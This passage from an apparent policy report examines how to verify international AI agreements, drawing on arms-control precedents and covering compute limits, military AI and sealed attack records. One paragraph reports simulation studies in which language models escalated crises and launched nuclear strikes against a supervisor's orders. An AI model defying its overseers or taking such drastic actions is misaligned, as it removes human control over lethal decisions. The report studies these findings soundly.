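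Some of the state's own staff already know the relevant code, so they could check the declaration against it first. If that did not settle the question, Baker and colleagues would let the agreed program release more than a yes or no. As a last resort, inspectors might read the code themselves, but the system would then no longer protect the state's secrets.

The body may also have to decide whether a company acted alone or the government was involved. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations in their territory. If a government failed to report a violation it could have noticed, that would suggest it was complicit.

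Other states could respond by inspecting more closely, restricting trade or ending their own restraint. Baker and colleagues would also allow partial penalties for ambiguous findings, because a state might otherwise commit many small violations that nobody could prove but that together amount to a serious one.

### When a state blames a fault

A state that fails a check can blame an equipment fault to hide cheating, but the explanation may well be true. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* gives the example of a mismatched hash, which could result from cheating, from a stray particle that altered a computer's memory, or from checking software that misjudged an unusual case. If other states accept every such excuse, the risk of detection no longer deters cheating, but if they treat every fault as cheating, the agreement will soon collapse. The draft therefore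 calls for tests to identify typical false alarms before the system goes into use.

Suppose joint tests show that one honest segment in 1,000 fails, as in the earlier example. One failure among 20 segments could then be bad luck, but three or more would happen by chance only about once in a million such tests. If nobody had measured the fault rate, the state could claim that one honest segment in ten normally fails. At that rate, three or more failures would occur by chance in about a third of tests.

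This calculation assumes that faults are independent. One damaged machine could spoil several segments, so the body should check whether the failures came from the same machine and whether that machine also fails on harmless work. A state might also bring poor equipment to the joint tests to make faults look common. Inspectors could prevent this by choosing the test machines at random from those the state uses. Even then, a cheating state could try to keep its failures close to the agreed rate, so the body would have to count them over many months.

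### North Korea's refusal in 1993

North Korea's dispute with the IAEA went through most of these steps and broke down over access. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), North Korea declared its nuclear material in May 1992 and said it had separated plutonium from used fuel at its new plant only once. By July the agency's samples contradicted this. The waste and the declared plutonium didn't match, which suggested that there was also undeclared plutonium and waste the inspectors hadn't been shown. In a briefing to the Security Council, the IAEA (1993) compared the two to mismatched gloves. It also said errors in such declarations were common and closer investigation normally cleared them up.

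The agency took more samples, requested operating records and questioned the government. In September its officials briefly visited two suspected sites and concluded that one had nothing to do with nuclear work. At the other, they saw a one-storey building containing military equipment. Satellite pictures taken during construction later showed a lower floor that looked designed for nuclear waste.

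North Korea refused to let the agency return and take samples. It said the building was military and objected to the use of information from a third party. The agency replied that a military label couldn't exempt a site if evidence linked it to nuclear work, and offered to discuss ways of protecting legitimate secrets. The agency's position was stronger because its own samples had contradicted North Korea's declaration, so it did not have to rely on foreign intelligence alone.

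On 9 February 1993 the agency requested a special inspection, which it had never done before for an undeclared site. Its governing board supported the request after seeing the satellite pictures in a closed session. North Korea announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the board found that North Korea had broken its obligations by denying the agency access, and that the agency could not rule out the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. Neither finding required proof that North Korea was building a bomb.

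The board referred the case to the Security Council, but the inspectors still had no access to the sites. A later IAEA report said that the question remained unresolved and that checks on declared installations had also deteriorated. In a statement on the IAEA's website, North Korea accused the United States of using inspections to strangle its political system. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The agency's procedure had exposed a false or incomplete declaration, but only governments could have penalised North Korea for refusing access.

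### Inspections nobody requests

No government has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The power to request one may have deterred some cheating, but we can't tell from the lack of requests. A government that requests an inspection makes a serious accusation, may expose an intelligence source, and looks foolish if inspectors find nothing. If only one suspicion in twelve were justified, most of its accusations would be wrong.

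New START's yearly inspection quotas avoided much of this difficulty, because neither side had to accuse the other before making a visit. An AI agreement could also give each party a few short-notice inspections a year, all of which it would be expected to use. The parties would still have to agree on the number.

### How much doubt is acceptable

The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on how many inspections to allow each year when they tried to ban all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect some of the places where tremors occurred. In August 1960 the United States suggested 20 inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. The Soviets withdrew their offer the following year, saying the West only wanted to send "NATO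 spies".

Moscow later returned to two or three inspections a year. Kennedy wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that the United States had come down to between eight and ten and had hoped for a similar concession. By February 1963 Washington was asking for seven. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Kennedy's science adviser, Wiesner, reported a complete impasse. The administration had considered five or six, but there was no evidence that Moscow would agree. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that American officials also disagreed among themselves about how many they needed. The treaty signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in outer space, as the National Security Archive (2003) notes, but allowed them underground.

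Seismology could not determine how many inspections were needed. Suppose, for example, that scientists could narrow each year's tremors to 20 suspicious ones, one of which was a secret test. Three random inspections would have a 15 percent chance of finding it, and seven would have a 35 percent chance. If a 20 percent chance of being caught is enough to deter a cheat, seven inspections are enough and three are not. If it takes 50 percent, neither number is enough. Better instruments could shorten the list of suspicious tremors, but governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

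Nancy Gallagher has studied these disputes since *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990). As Daley summarises her argument, technical evidence limits the reasonable answers, but political actors decide which one counts as adequate. For example, a state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Both sides of the test ban debate relied on real physics, but opponents assumed muffling would be easy and treated any remaining risk as unacceptable, while supporters emphasised how hard it would be and what a state would lose if caught.

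The two governments also disagreed about what inspection was for. According to a study from the research institute SIPRI, Washington thought promises to disarm were empty without adequate control, while Moscow thought inspections before disarmament were little different from espionage. Secrecy makes such disputes harder for outsiders to judge. *Politics of verification* describes supporters of arms control who exaggerate what satellites can see and opponents who exaggerate Soviet cheating, while the public has few facts to check either claim against.

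Negotiators on AI can reduce the room for this by stating their standard in numbers. They might require a 95 percent chance of detecting within a week the diversion of 2,150 chips to a forbidden run. Governments would still choose all three figures politically, but engineers could test whether a proposed system met them. Daley recommends joint tests against agreed methods of cheating, with disclosed funding and independent replication. A panel that both sides trust would keep sensitive methods secret but publish its conclusions and their margins of error. Opponents could still argue that the standard was too low, but they would find it harder to invent a new technical objection each time agreement was near.

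### Finding out in time

American negotiators have tried to define adequate verification partly by its speed. Paul Nitze, who negotiated the 1987 missile treaty, wanted the United States to be able to detect any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side the benefit, according to New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*. Secretary of State James Baker later added that verification should detect patterns of smaller violations.

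The IAEA similarly inspects most nuclear material every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon.

Baker mentions critics who argue that these intervals are out of date because modern equipment enriches uranium much faster than when the agency chose them. Better algorithms could similarly make an AI inspection schedule obsolete. If the parties lowered the limit to 10²⁵ operations, 10,000 hidden chips could exceed it in 29 days instead of 290, and the 14-day procedure would take up about half of that time.

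If the defence ministry's 10,000 chips had secretly joined the declared run from the start, the run would have passed the limit of 10²⁶ after about 72 days. If daily checks had raised an alarm on day 7, the 14-day procedure would have ended on day 21, about seven weeks before the run passed the limit. If the checking body had first examined the records on day 90, the model would already have existed and the state could have copied it to other sites. Daley calls a finding that comes after training and copying "information, not a warning". North Korea's case took about nine months to go from the first contradictory samples to the Security Council, long enough for three 90-day runs.

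Daley wants checks during training, a rapid challenge process and consequences that increase in agreed stages, such as closer inspection or the loss of market access. Baker and colleagues would let the checking body demand a pause in extreme cases, although a pause at declared sites would not stop work at a hidden one. Because most alarms are false, a pause should not follow the first failed check. It could begin automatically if a second, independent test also failed and the state then missed a deadline for providing records or access. Training would stay paused until the state provided them.

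## Applying the checks to military programmes

In the example state with 40,000 chips, the defence ministry runs all its AI in one building with 10,000 chips. Real armed forces also use AI to advise officers and guide weapons, and a check designed for a data centre may be useless on a drone.

### Data centres, command posts and weapons

A military training run uses the same chips, cables and power as a civilian one. Harack and colleagues expect compliance with data-centre rules to become verifiable within a few years, even for armies and intelligence agencies. A data centre stays in one place, so inspectors can watch every cable that leaves it and test sealed records as they would at a civilian site.

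AI that advises commanders is harder to check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an American programme, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, that gathers information from sensors, makes sense of it and helps commanders act on it. AI matters most in the middle step, where it sorts incoming information faster than staff officers can. The Pentagon also plans to connect the programme to its command system for nuclear weapons. Inspectors could test the underlying model in a neutral data centre, but only records of real planning would show how officers use its advice.

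A rival has some reason to worry about that advice. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models by Xu and colleagues, models launched simulated nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's orders. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, and simulations are a poor guide to how a model would behave in a working headquarters. The results still explain why other states would want to know that an officer can overrule the model.

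For rules on AI-enabled weapons, Harack and colleagues rate verification as "very limited" today and still only "limited" after five years of effort. They attribute this to technical limits and political sensitivity, and an armed drone illustrates both. It carries its own computer and may lose contact with its base, so there is no fixed cable to monitor. Coe and Vaynman's tradeoff is also severe here, because an inspector who studied the drone's sensors and software closely enough to understand how it picks targets would also learn how to hide from it.

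### Why software has no neutron detector

The 1987 missile treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and inspectors could not tell the two apart from the outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so experts developed a detector that distinguished them by the neutrons they emitted. Specialists on both sides could check the reading against known physics.

Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent, because no instrument lets experts determine in advance whether a system will do harm. The nearest candidate is interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. They judge that its methods do not yet produce evidence all experts would accept.

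This argument is weaker for data centres, where inspectors can count chips, meter power and compare hashes, and both sides can repeat the measurements. These measurements show the size of a training run or the identity of a model, not how the model will behave, but the neutron detector did not predict behaviour either. It measured a quantity that both governments had agreed to use to distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one. Governments can use the number of operations in the same way to distinguish banned training runs from permitted ones. Nobody has found a comparable quantity for autonomous weapons, because a drone that waits for a human command may be physically identical to one that does not.

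*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) explains that if a remotely controlled weapon already finds and tracks targets, its owner may only have to change a software setting to let it attack by itself. Inspectors could not rule out such a change by reading the software, even if an army allowed it. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) points out that the owner could load a different version after they left.

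A ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be much easier to check, since inspectors could look for bomb bays and gun mounts. But about 40 countries already had armed drones when Altmann wrote, and he did not expect those countries to give them up soon.

### Exempting military AI

Several civilian instruments avoid these difficulties by excluding military AI. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI excludes national defence, and the scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly created in 2025 covers only non-military uses.

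States may have to exempt military programmes to reach any agreement at all. An agreement limited to civilian developers would still cover much of the most advanced work. Inspectors would stay away from war plans, and the checking body could build a record of keeping secrets before anyone asked it to do more. However, the European instruments exist mainly to protect people from harm in civilian life, so they lose far less by exempting military programmes than would a treaty meant to reassure a rival's military.

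In the example, the exemption would change the state's claim from "nobody here has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations" to "no civilian here has". Re-running samples of the declared training would still account for any part of it done on the ministry's chips. But the state could no longer show that the ministry had not done a separate run of that size, which would take its 10,000 chips about 290 days.

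The ministry could also take over 20,000 of the civilian chips. With 30,000 in total, it could reach the limit in about 96 days, while the state's declared civilian programme would look smaller than before. The ministry could then hand the finished model to a civilian company.

A cap on exempt chips would remove part of this problem. At the speed assumed in the example, one chip performs about 1.26 × 10²² operations a year, so reaching the limit in a year would take

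10²⁶ / (1.26 × 10²²) ≈ 7,900 chips

If the parties wanted at least a year's warning, the state could exempt just under 7,900 of the ministry's chips and would have to open the other 2,100 or so to checks. If better algorithms led the parties to lower the limit to 10²⁵, the cap would fall to about 790 chips, and most of the ministry's computing would come under inspection.

### Using the civilian methods on military chips

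The alternative is to check the ministry's computing the same way as everyone else's. This is the only option that closes the gap, and inspectors would still check only whether each server had been used in a run above the limit.

The ministry would still have to accept monitors on its cables and let a sample of its records go to the neutral data centre. The timing of its work could reveal preparations for war. Harack and colleagues include the delay between an activity and its verification among the terms states can negotiate. A ministry would presumably ask for a long delay, but a 90-day run could then finish before anyone checked it.

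Moving the ministry's chips into a separate building would make the checks easier to accept. Suppose, for illustration, that a new building with its power supply costs $10 million per megawatt. The ministry's 10,000 chips need about 15 megawatts, so it would cost about $150 million. The ministry could also no longer lend its idle chips to civilian users next door. If a fifth of them stood idle on average, at a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the loss would be

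2,000 × $2 × 8,760 hours ≈ $35 million a year

In return, inspectors could study the 30,000 civilian chips closely and monitor the few cables between the two buildings. They would still need some way to check for forbidden runs inside the ministry's building. That building would also become an easier target for an enemy.

To reduce that danger, Harack and colleagues recommend research on data centres in containers, which armed forces could move to undisclosed locations while monitoring continued. The ministry might divide its chips among 20 containers of 500 each. One container alone would take almost 16 years to reach the limit, so the checking body would mainly have to confirm that the containers had not trained a model together. A monitor fixed to each container could restrict its outside connections. But if a monitor failed or reported tampering, inspectors could not visit the container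 without learning where it was. The parties would need a rule for such cases, perhaps requiring the ministry to bring the container to an agreed site within a few days.

### Checking procedures instead of systems

A less intrusive approach is to check whether an army followed the right procedure. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined it to determine, before adopting a new weapon, whether its use would be unlawful. The United States has not joined but conducts its own legal reviews. An AI treaty could require a state to show that it had completed such a review, tested the system and trained the people who use it.

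Showing reviews to the checking body would work for all three kinds of military AI, including advice to commanders, where few other checks are possible. The reviews often exist already, and a ministry could redact the technical passages. It could also send the checking body a hash of each review on the day it was finished, so that the body could detect a more flattering version written after an accident. If the review included a hash of the tested software, inspectors could later ask whether the weapon still used the same version.

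The weakness of procedural checks is that each state evaluates its own systems. A test report may be genuine even though the test was easy, and the army can update the software the following week. The checks are therefore likely to catch carelessness more often than deliberate cheating. Catching carelessness is still useful, because a rival's badly tested weapon can start a war that neither government wanted.

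### Sealing a record of every attack

Inspectors can't establish beforehand that a weapon will attack only on a human's order, so Gubrud and Altmann propose checking afterwards whether a human gave the order. Their treaty would require a responsible person to select each target and order each attack. The state would record every attack and keep the recording, and a treaty organisation would hold a hash of it.

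When an operator orders an attack, a recorder saves what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands given, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. These codes could come from physical keys that the weapon needs in order to work. A separate device then computes a hash of the recording, adds the time, and sends both to another such device on the weapon. Gubrud and Altmann call these devices "glass boxes" because their hardware and software are open to everyone.

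The second box records when the weapon fires. If the console's time is earlier than the weapon's, and the weapon's box also contains the console's hash, the two were in contact and the command came before the shot. A weapon that destroys itself in the attack would first send its data to the console.

The treaty organisation would collect the hashes during inspections or over a secure link. After some months, but probably not much more than a year, it would request the recordings of certain attacks. By then the recordings should no longer help an enemy in the field. Altmann suggests choosing attacks at random or when something looks suspicious, such as a weapon reacting faster than a person could or a swarm splitting into more groups than the available operators could control.

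Armed forces already routinely record their remote attacks, so Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible compared with the cost of the weapons. Gubrud and Altmann would exempt some defences against incoming missiles and shells, where a human is too slow, as long as a person supervises them and they never target people.

The scheme could fail if a state kept unregistered weapons that have no glass box, though the country they attacked would know when and where it was hit and could demand the matching record. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann add routine visits to factories, stores and bases. They expect national intelligence to reveal any secret programme large enough to pose a strategic threat. This seems more plausible for a fleet of large aircraft than for small drones, which a state could convert to autonomous use by changing their software.

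The hashes may also give information to a thief who stole the organisation's database, although Gubrud and Altmann write that the thief would find only gibberish. Each hash comes with a time, so the thief could count the attacks and see when they happened. The state could hide this pattern by sealing one entry per console per minute, whether or not anyone fired, and combining the day's 1,440 entries in a hash tree. It would send only the top hash, as in Philippe and colleagues' escrow for North Korea.

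A genuine recording also doesn't establish that the operator made a real decision. An officer who approves every target the computer suggests will leave a complete set of valid records. Gubrud and Altmann would therefore require commanders to have enough information to judge a target without relying on the machine's assessment, and to hold fire otherwise. That standard is much stricter than requiring someone to press a button, and much harder to check.

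Nobody has yet tested the whole scheme. Altmann calls for simulations and a systematic study of how states might cheat.

### The promise made in Shenzhen

On 20 November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. The two presidents had just met in Shenzhen, but no written statement released after the talks contained the promise. Bessent described the agreement in three ways in one interview, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and that nobody should launch a major operation without a human involved.

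Suppose a general orders an offensive, and during it a drone chooses and destroys a lorry without human approval. This breaks the promise as Bessent first described it. It may comply with the version about major actions, depending on whether destroying one lorry counts as major. It complies with the last version, because a human launched the operation. Inspectors could not check compliance without knowing which version the presidents had agreed on.

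They would also need to define "involved". Gubrud and Altmann found a similar gap in the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, which required an operator to select the target but did not define "select". It could mean marking a target on the screen, or only saying "go" when the computer proposed one.

If the two governments settled these questions, the promise would divide into several claims.

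| Claim | Records needed | Secrets at risk | What could be shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing orders require a human to approve major operations | Orders and training manuals | Who may authorise what | That the orders exist |
| A human ordered each remote attack | Sealed recordings from console and weapon | Tactics, sensor quality, names of operators | That a command came before each sampled attack |
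| Officers considered the AI's advice before acting | The advice, other information they had, time taken | War plans and intelligence sources | How long they took, but not what they thought |
| No weapon can attack without a command | Control software | The weapon's design and weaknesses | Almost nothing, since the owner can change the software |
| No AI can order a nuclear launch | Design of the nuclear command system | How to block or fake a launch order | Little beyond the government's word |

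The claim about remote attacks is the most likely to yield real evidence. If a country carried out 400 such attacks in three months and 5 percent of them had no human command, opening 60 randomly chosen recordings would give about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the attacks without a command. The recordings could go to a neutral data centre, so that the rival's officers learned only whether each contained a valid command.

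A programme could also report how quickly people made decisions. An officer who approved 300 targets in an hour would spend an average of 12 seconds on each, which few people would call careful judgement. The programme could release the average time without revealing any target. An army that knew about this test could make its officers wait before approving each target, but that would at least give them time to think.

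The United States and China are not at war, so there may be few attacks to examine. They could use the recorders in military exercises and open some of the results to inspection. This would show that the equipment works and that units have practised giving the commands, but not that the units would behave the same way in a war over Taiwan. A government that planned to start that war with an autonomous attack would hardly expect to hand over the recordings a year later. After-the-fact checks are therefore best suited to limited conflicts, in which both sides still care about their reputations and the agreement.

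### What governments say they would share

Governments have so far been more willing to exchange policies than records. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (Afina, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, summarises five regional consultations on military AI, held in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York in 2025 before a summit in Spain. Officials shared national strategies and policy documents, and described good practices in buying AI systems, reviewing their legality and coordinating between institutions.

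A procedural check would use these materials. They reveal far less than training logs or recordings of attacks, and a government can choose which ones to present. Participants repeatedly said that trust between states needed to improve, and wanted neutral, independent channels for talking to governments and industry. Many states preferred to hold intergovernmental discussions at the UN rather than at separate summits. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, report that the UN added a forum on military AI this year.

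The UN talks on autonomous weapons are more advanced, but they concern what the rules should be. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 members decide by consensus. In 2023 the members asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement. By September 2026 more than 70 states supported the resulting text as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Human Rights Watch also judged the text good enough to start from in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

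The members' conference in Geneva ended on 21 November, the day after Bessent's interview, without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them. The conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to write an agreement, and postponed the decision on whether it would be binding. The Swiss government called this outcome a significant step forward, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) called it watered down.

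Washington's position in Geneva is consistent with the promise that Bessent described, since a government can favour human control and still refuse to make it a legal duty. But it suggests that the United States would resist a treaty organisation with the right to request recordings of its attacks. Russia would probably resist one too, since it has argued in the same talks that humanitarian concerns must be balanced against states' defence interests.

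Altmann noted in 2024 that verification had played a smaller part in this debate than in earlier arms control. An American commission on AI had already said that limits on AI-enabled weapons could not yet be technically verified, but it recommended looking for ways to verify them. The experts could use their two extra years to test the glass boxes in simulations, without any government first having to accept a binding treaty.

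## What checking does to confidence between states

Sharing data can make governments less afraid of one another, as they often hope, but a rival may also disbelieve the data or search them for secrets, and a request for more data can look like spying. Which of these happens matters in practice to the United States and China, because they began talking about AI in 2026 without agreeing to any checks.

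### Measures for rivals who want to avoid an accidental war

The defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre apply the theory of confidence-building to military AI in *AI and International Stability* (2021), written for the Washington think tank CNAS. They start from the interest that even enemies share in avoiding a war neither chose. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in June 1963 to set up a hotline between their leaders. In 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres between their ships and set up regular consultations. A European security conference in Helsinki formally adopted the idea of confidence-building in 1975.

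Such measures fall into four groups. States can share information, admit inspectors or observers, agree on how their forces should behave when they meet, or limit the readiness and operations of those forces. Horowitz and Scharre suggest versions for AI and describe the drawbacks of most of them.

| Measure | What it might achieve | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Public principles for military AI | Officials who care about safety can cite them | They ring hollow if the state acts otherwise |
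| Unofficial talks between academics | Experts learn how the other side thinks | Nobody is bound by the result |
| Direct talks between armed forces | One side can ask how the other's drone will behave | They are hardest to arrange when trust is lowest |
| A code of conduct | States know what to expect of each other | A state that obeys it is exposed if others cheat |
| Sharing how weapons are tested | Fewer unreliable weapons enter service | A rival's weapons may get better |
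| An agreement on incidents between autonomous systems | Fewer clashes in contested areas | Owners may not be able to predict their own systems |

A government can therefore lose something even from an exchange with no inspections. Teaching a rival to test its drones properly reduces the risk that they start a war by accident, but it also improves the rival's chances of winning a war.

The record since the Cold War is mixed. CNAS gives the example of China and India, whose agreements on their disputed border did not prevent deadly clashes in 2020. But the soldiers mostly avoided using firearms, as earlier agreements required, which probably saved lives. Talks about cyber operations have achieved less, partly because governments could not agree on basic definitions.

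### The case for talking first

In a Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) advise the two governments to exchange technical methods without negotiating. Specialists would meet regularly to compare how they test models before release, check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or weapons, and keep it under control. Neither side would make its own precautions conditional on the other's.

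This approach avoids much of the verification problem. If Chinese engineers describe a better way to test whether a model can help design a pathogen, American engineers can check whether it works without having to trust the people who sent it. Each country also gains if the other uses the method, because a pathogen released in either one could reach both.

MacCarthy and Schonander cite the 2024 statement in which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government had its own reasons for that policy, so neither needed a concession from the other. They negotiated only when and how to announce it.

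Other analysts wanted more ambitious talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hoped for agreements that would constrain AI development in both countries, while the industry analyst Paul Triolo suggested defining red lines on issues such as cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think red lines might come later, once the exchanges have restored some trust. They would also exclude chip export controls, China's policy of releasing model weights, and Chinese access to American models from the talks.

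The proposal to share safety tests is easy to start because it requires little of states. However, it does not address the main fear, because a government that shares an excellent safety test may still be training a forbidden model.

### The case for checked claims

A rival who suspects cheating learns little from a statement that a cheat would make too. This is why Harack and colleagues put so much effort into evidence that does not depend on a state's word. If *h* is the rival's initial estimate of the chance that the state is honest, and *q* is the share of cheats who would pass the same test, then after an honest-looking result the estimate should be

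*h* / (*h* + (1 − *h*)*q*)

assuming that honest states always pass. Take a rival who thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the 40,000-chip state is keeping to the limit on training runs. The state declares that it is. Nearly every cheat would say the same, perhaps 95 percent of them, so the estimate rises only to 71 percent. If the state passes a check that catches half of all cheats, the estimate rises to 82 percent. With a check that catches nine in ten, it reaches 96 percent.

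The amount of data does not appear in the formula, so a state could send its rival a million pages without changing the rival's confidence if a cheating state could have sent the same pages. One random sample of sealed records could be far more persuasive.

Initial suspicion still matters. A rival who was 20 percent sure beforehand would be only 71 percent sure after the strictest of these checks, and might reasonably want another. The formula also assumes that the result is believable, but a rival who thinks the state has corrupted the checking equipment will give the result much less weight. The formula also leaves out the downsides of being checked, which are Daley's starting point.

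### How checking can feed suspicion

Daley considers an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare every very large training run in advance and let the other side monitor it. The agreement would not limit the size of the runs. Its purpose would be to give warning, so that neither government had to prepare constantly for a surprise.

Both governments might want this modest bargain if they expected to keep catching up with each other, but a government that expected a small lead to become a permanent monopoly would lose by giving warning. Daley points out that verification can't give a government an interest in restraint if it doesn't already have one.

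Even if states have an interest in checks, fear of spying can lead the inspected state to restrict its data, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Politicians and security agencies in the rival country then use that uncertainty to demand a stricter standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which renews the fear of spying. Better AI speeds up this cycle by improving both the monitoring and the spying.

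Whether the loop settles depends on how strongly each side reacts. Imagine that the rival requests one extra unit of access, and the inspected state responds by withholding 0.6 units of other data. The rival asks for 0.6 units to replace them, the state withholds 0.36, and so on. In total the rival asks for

1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 units

which is a nuisance but comes to an end. If the state withheld 1.2 units for each one requested, the requests would grow until somebody walked out. Daley's remedy, separating the compliance answer from everything else in the data, would reduce the reaction. At 0.3 instead of 0.6, the total falls to about 1.4 units. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the reaction for AI.

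The talks that MacCarthy and Schonander favour raise some of the same fear. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials valued AI safety talks partly for what they reveal about Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. That may have been a good argument for persuading sceptics in Washington, but Chinese officials could also read it.

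### Seismologists who tested first

The most encouraging precedent for AI comes from the same dispute over nuclear tests in which talks broke down in 1963. In 1976, on Sweden's initiative, a disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts to study how countries could pool readings from their seismometers. No treaty required the work. In late 1984, when relations between Washington and Moscow were very bad, 37 countries held a two-month trial. They measured the time and strength of tremors and exchanged the figures over the network used by weather services.

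A second trial in 1991 included the full seismic recordings. The third began in January 1995 and tested a prototype international data centre near Washington. Formal negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty had started only a year earlier, and the 1996 treaty adopted much of what the scientists had developed.

Daley takes this as evidence that joint testing can come before political agreement. It also fits the view that governments should begin with technical exchanges, although these scientists went further than describing their methods to one another. They ran the same system and found out where it failed, so by the time diplomats needed figures on what the network could detect, people from many countries had helped to produce them.

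Seismic data was unusually easy for states to share, because scientists everywhere study earthquakes and recordings of distant tremors expose few military secrets. A rival state would have no such innocent use for an AI training log. The Group of Scientific Experts had established what the instruments could do, but the US Senate still rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999, partly because opponents doubted that its monitoring network would detect small tests. The treaty has never entered into force, though the unfinished network detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006.

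No one can show that the group brought about the treaty, either. The Soviet Union had collapsed by the time negotiations began, and governments might have agreed without two decades of trials, though probably with a less reliable network.

AI developers can't wait that long, since twenty years would fit about 80 consecutive 90-day training runs. Daley proposes short rounds of testing that could start as separate national exercises or unofficial ones. Unofficial testing has a precedent from 1986, when a private American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up seismic stations near the main Soviet nuclear test site before the two governments had agreed to anything similar. In an AI version, engineers from both countries might share a small cluster of ordinary chips, so neither government would have to open a real laboratory. One team could hide a training run on the cluster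 while the other searched for it. They could then measure how long the search took and what else the searchers learned.

### Biological reports that nobody checks

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year, and expanded the exchange in 1991. Each state should report by 15 April on its high-security laboratories, biological defence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, vaccine factories and any past weapons programme. A small UN office collects the forms but has no power to verify them.

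For more than thirty years, fewer than half of the members reported in a typical year. In 2021 roughly half of the 183 members did, the highest share up to then. Some of the members that don't report have few laboratories and few officials to fill in forms, so a missing report is weak evidence of a secret programme.

A submitted report isn't strong evidence of innocence either. The Soviet Union took part in the first exchanges while running an enormous secret biological weapons programme. In 1992 Russia acknowledged that the programme had existed, but the United States has continued to complain that Russia's reports leave important questions unanswered. In the formula, *q* was close to one, because a cheat could pass by sending in the form.

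The reports are still useful to countries that have no particular reason to suspect each other. They can show, for example, that a new laboratory works openly on animal vaccines, and investigators can compare a false entry with later evidence. But participation rates only measure how many governments filed reports, so they don't show how many felt safer afterwards.

Checks on biological sites have gone badly too. Under a 1992 arrangement, American and British teams visited several civilian sites in Russia, and Russian teams visited sites in the United States and Britain. Some visitors returned with new suspicions. The three governments could not agree on terms for visiting military sites, and the process gradually ended in the mid-1990s.

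This looks much like Daley's loop. The visits raised questions that only more intrusive visits could answer, and the hosts refused them. But Russia had inherited a real weapons programme and may still have been hiding some of it, which would be a simpler explanation for at least part of what happened. If so, the visitors were right to be suspicious, and the visits worked as they should by lowering confidence in a state that was cheating. We can't infer from this episode how two honest governments would have reacted.

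### The Vienna Document

The Vienna Document is the most developed example of confidence-building between armed forces. European governments adopted it in 1990 with the United States, Canada and the Soviet Union, and revised it several times. Its 57 participants agreed to exchange detailed information about their forces each year, announce larger exercises at least 42 days in advance, and invite observers to the largest ones. Each state must also accept up to three inspections a year on its territory, as well as visits to confirm its data about particular units.

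It grew out of a period in which openness and trust increased together. In 1986 the Soviet Union agreed for the first time to foreign inspections of its military exercises that it could not refuse. An American team inspected an exercise near Minsk in August 1987, and four months later the two countries signed their missile treaty. Access led to more access, which is the opposite of what Daley's loop predicts. However, Mikhail Gorbachev, who had come to power in 1985, wanted better relations and may have admitted inspectors because tensions were already easing. The effect of the inspections therefore can't be separated from his.

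Observers had a right to attend only when an exercise involved at least 13,000 troops. In 2017 Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 for a joint exercise, and Western governments suspected that the real number was several times higher. Russia also held large exercises at no notice, which the rules exempted from advance announcement. A training limit for AI would invite the same behaviour, with developers declaring many runs just below the limit or reporting one large run as several small ones.

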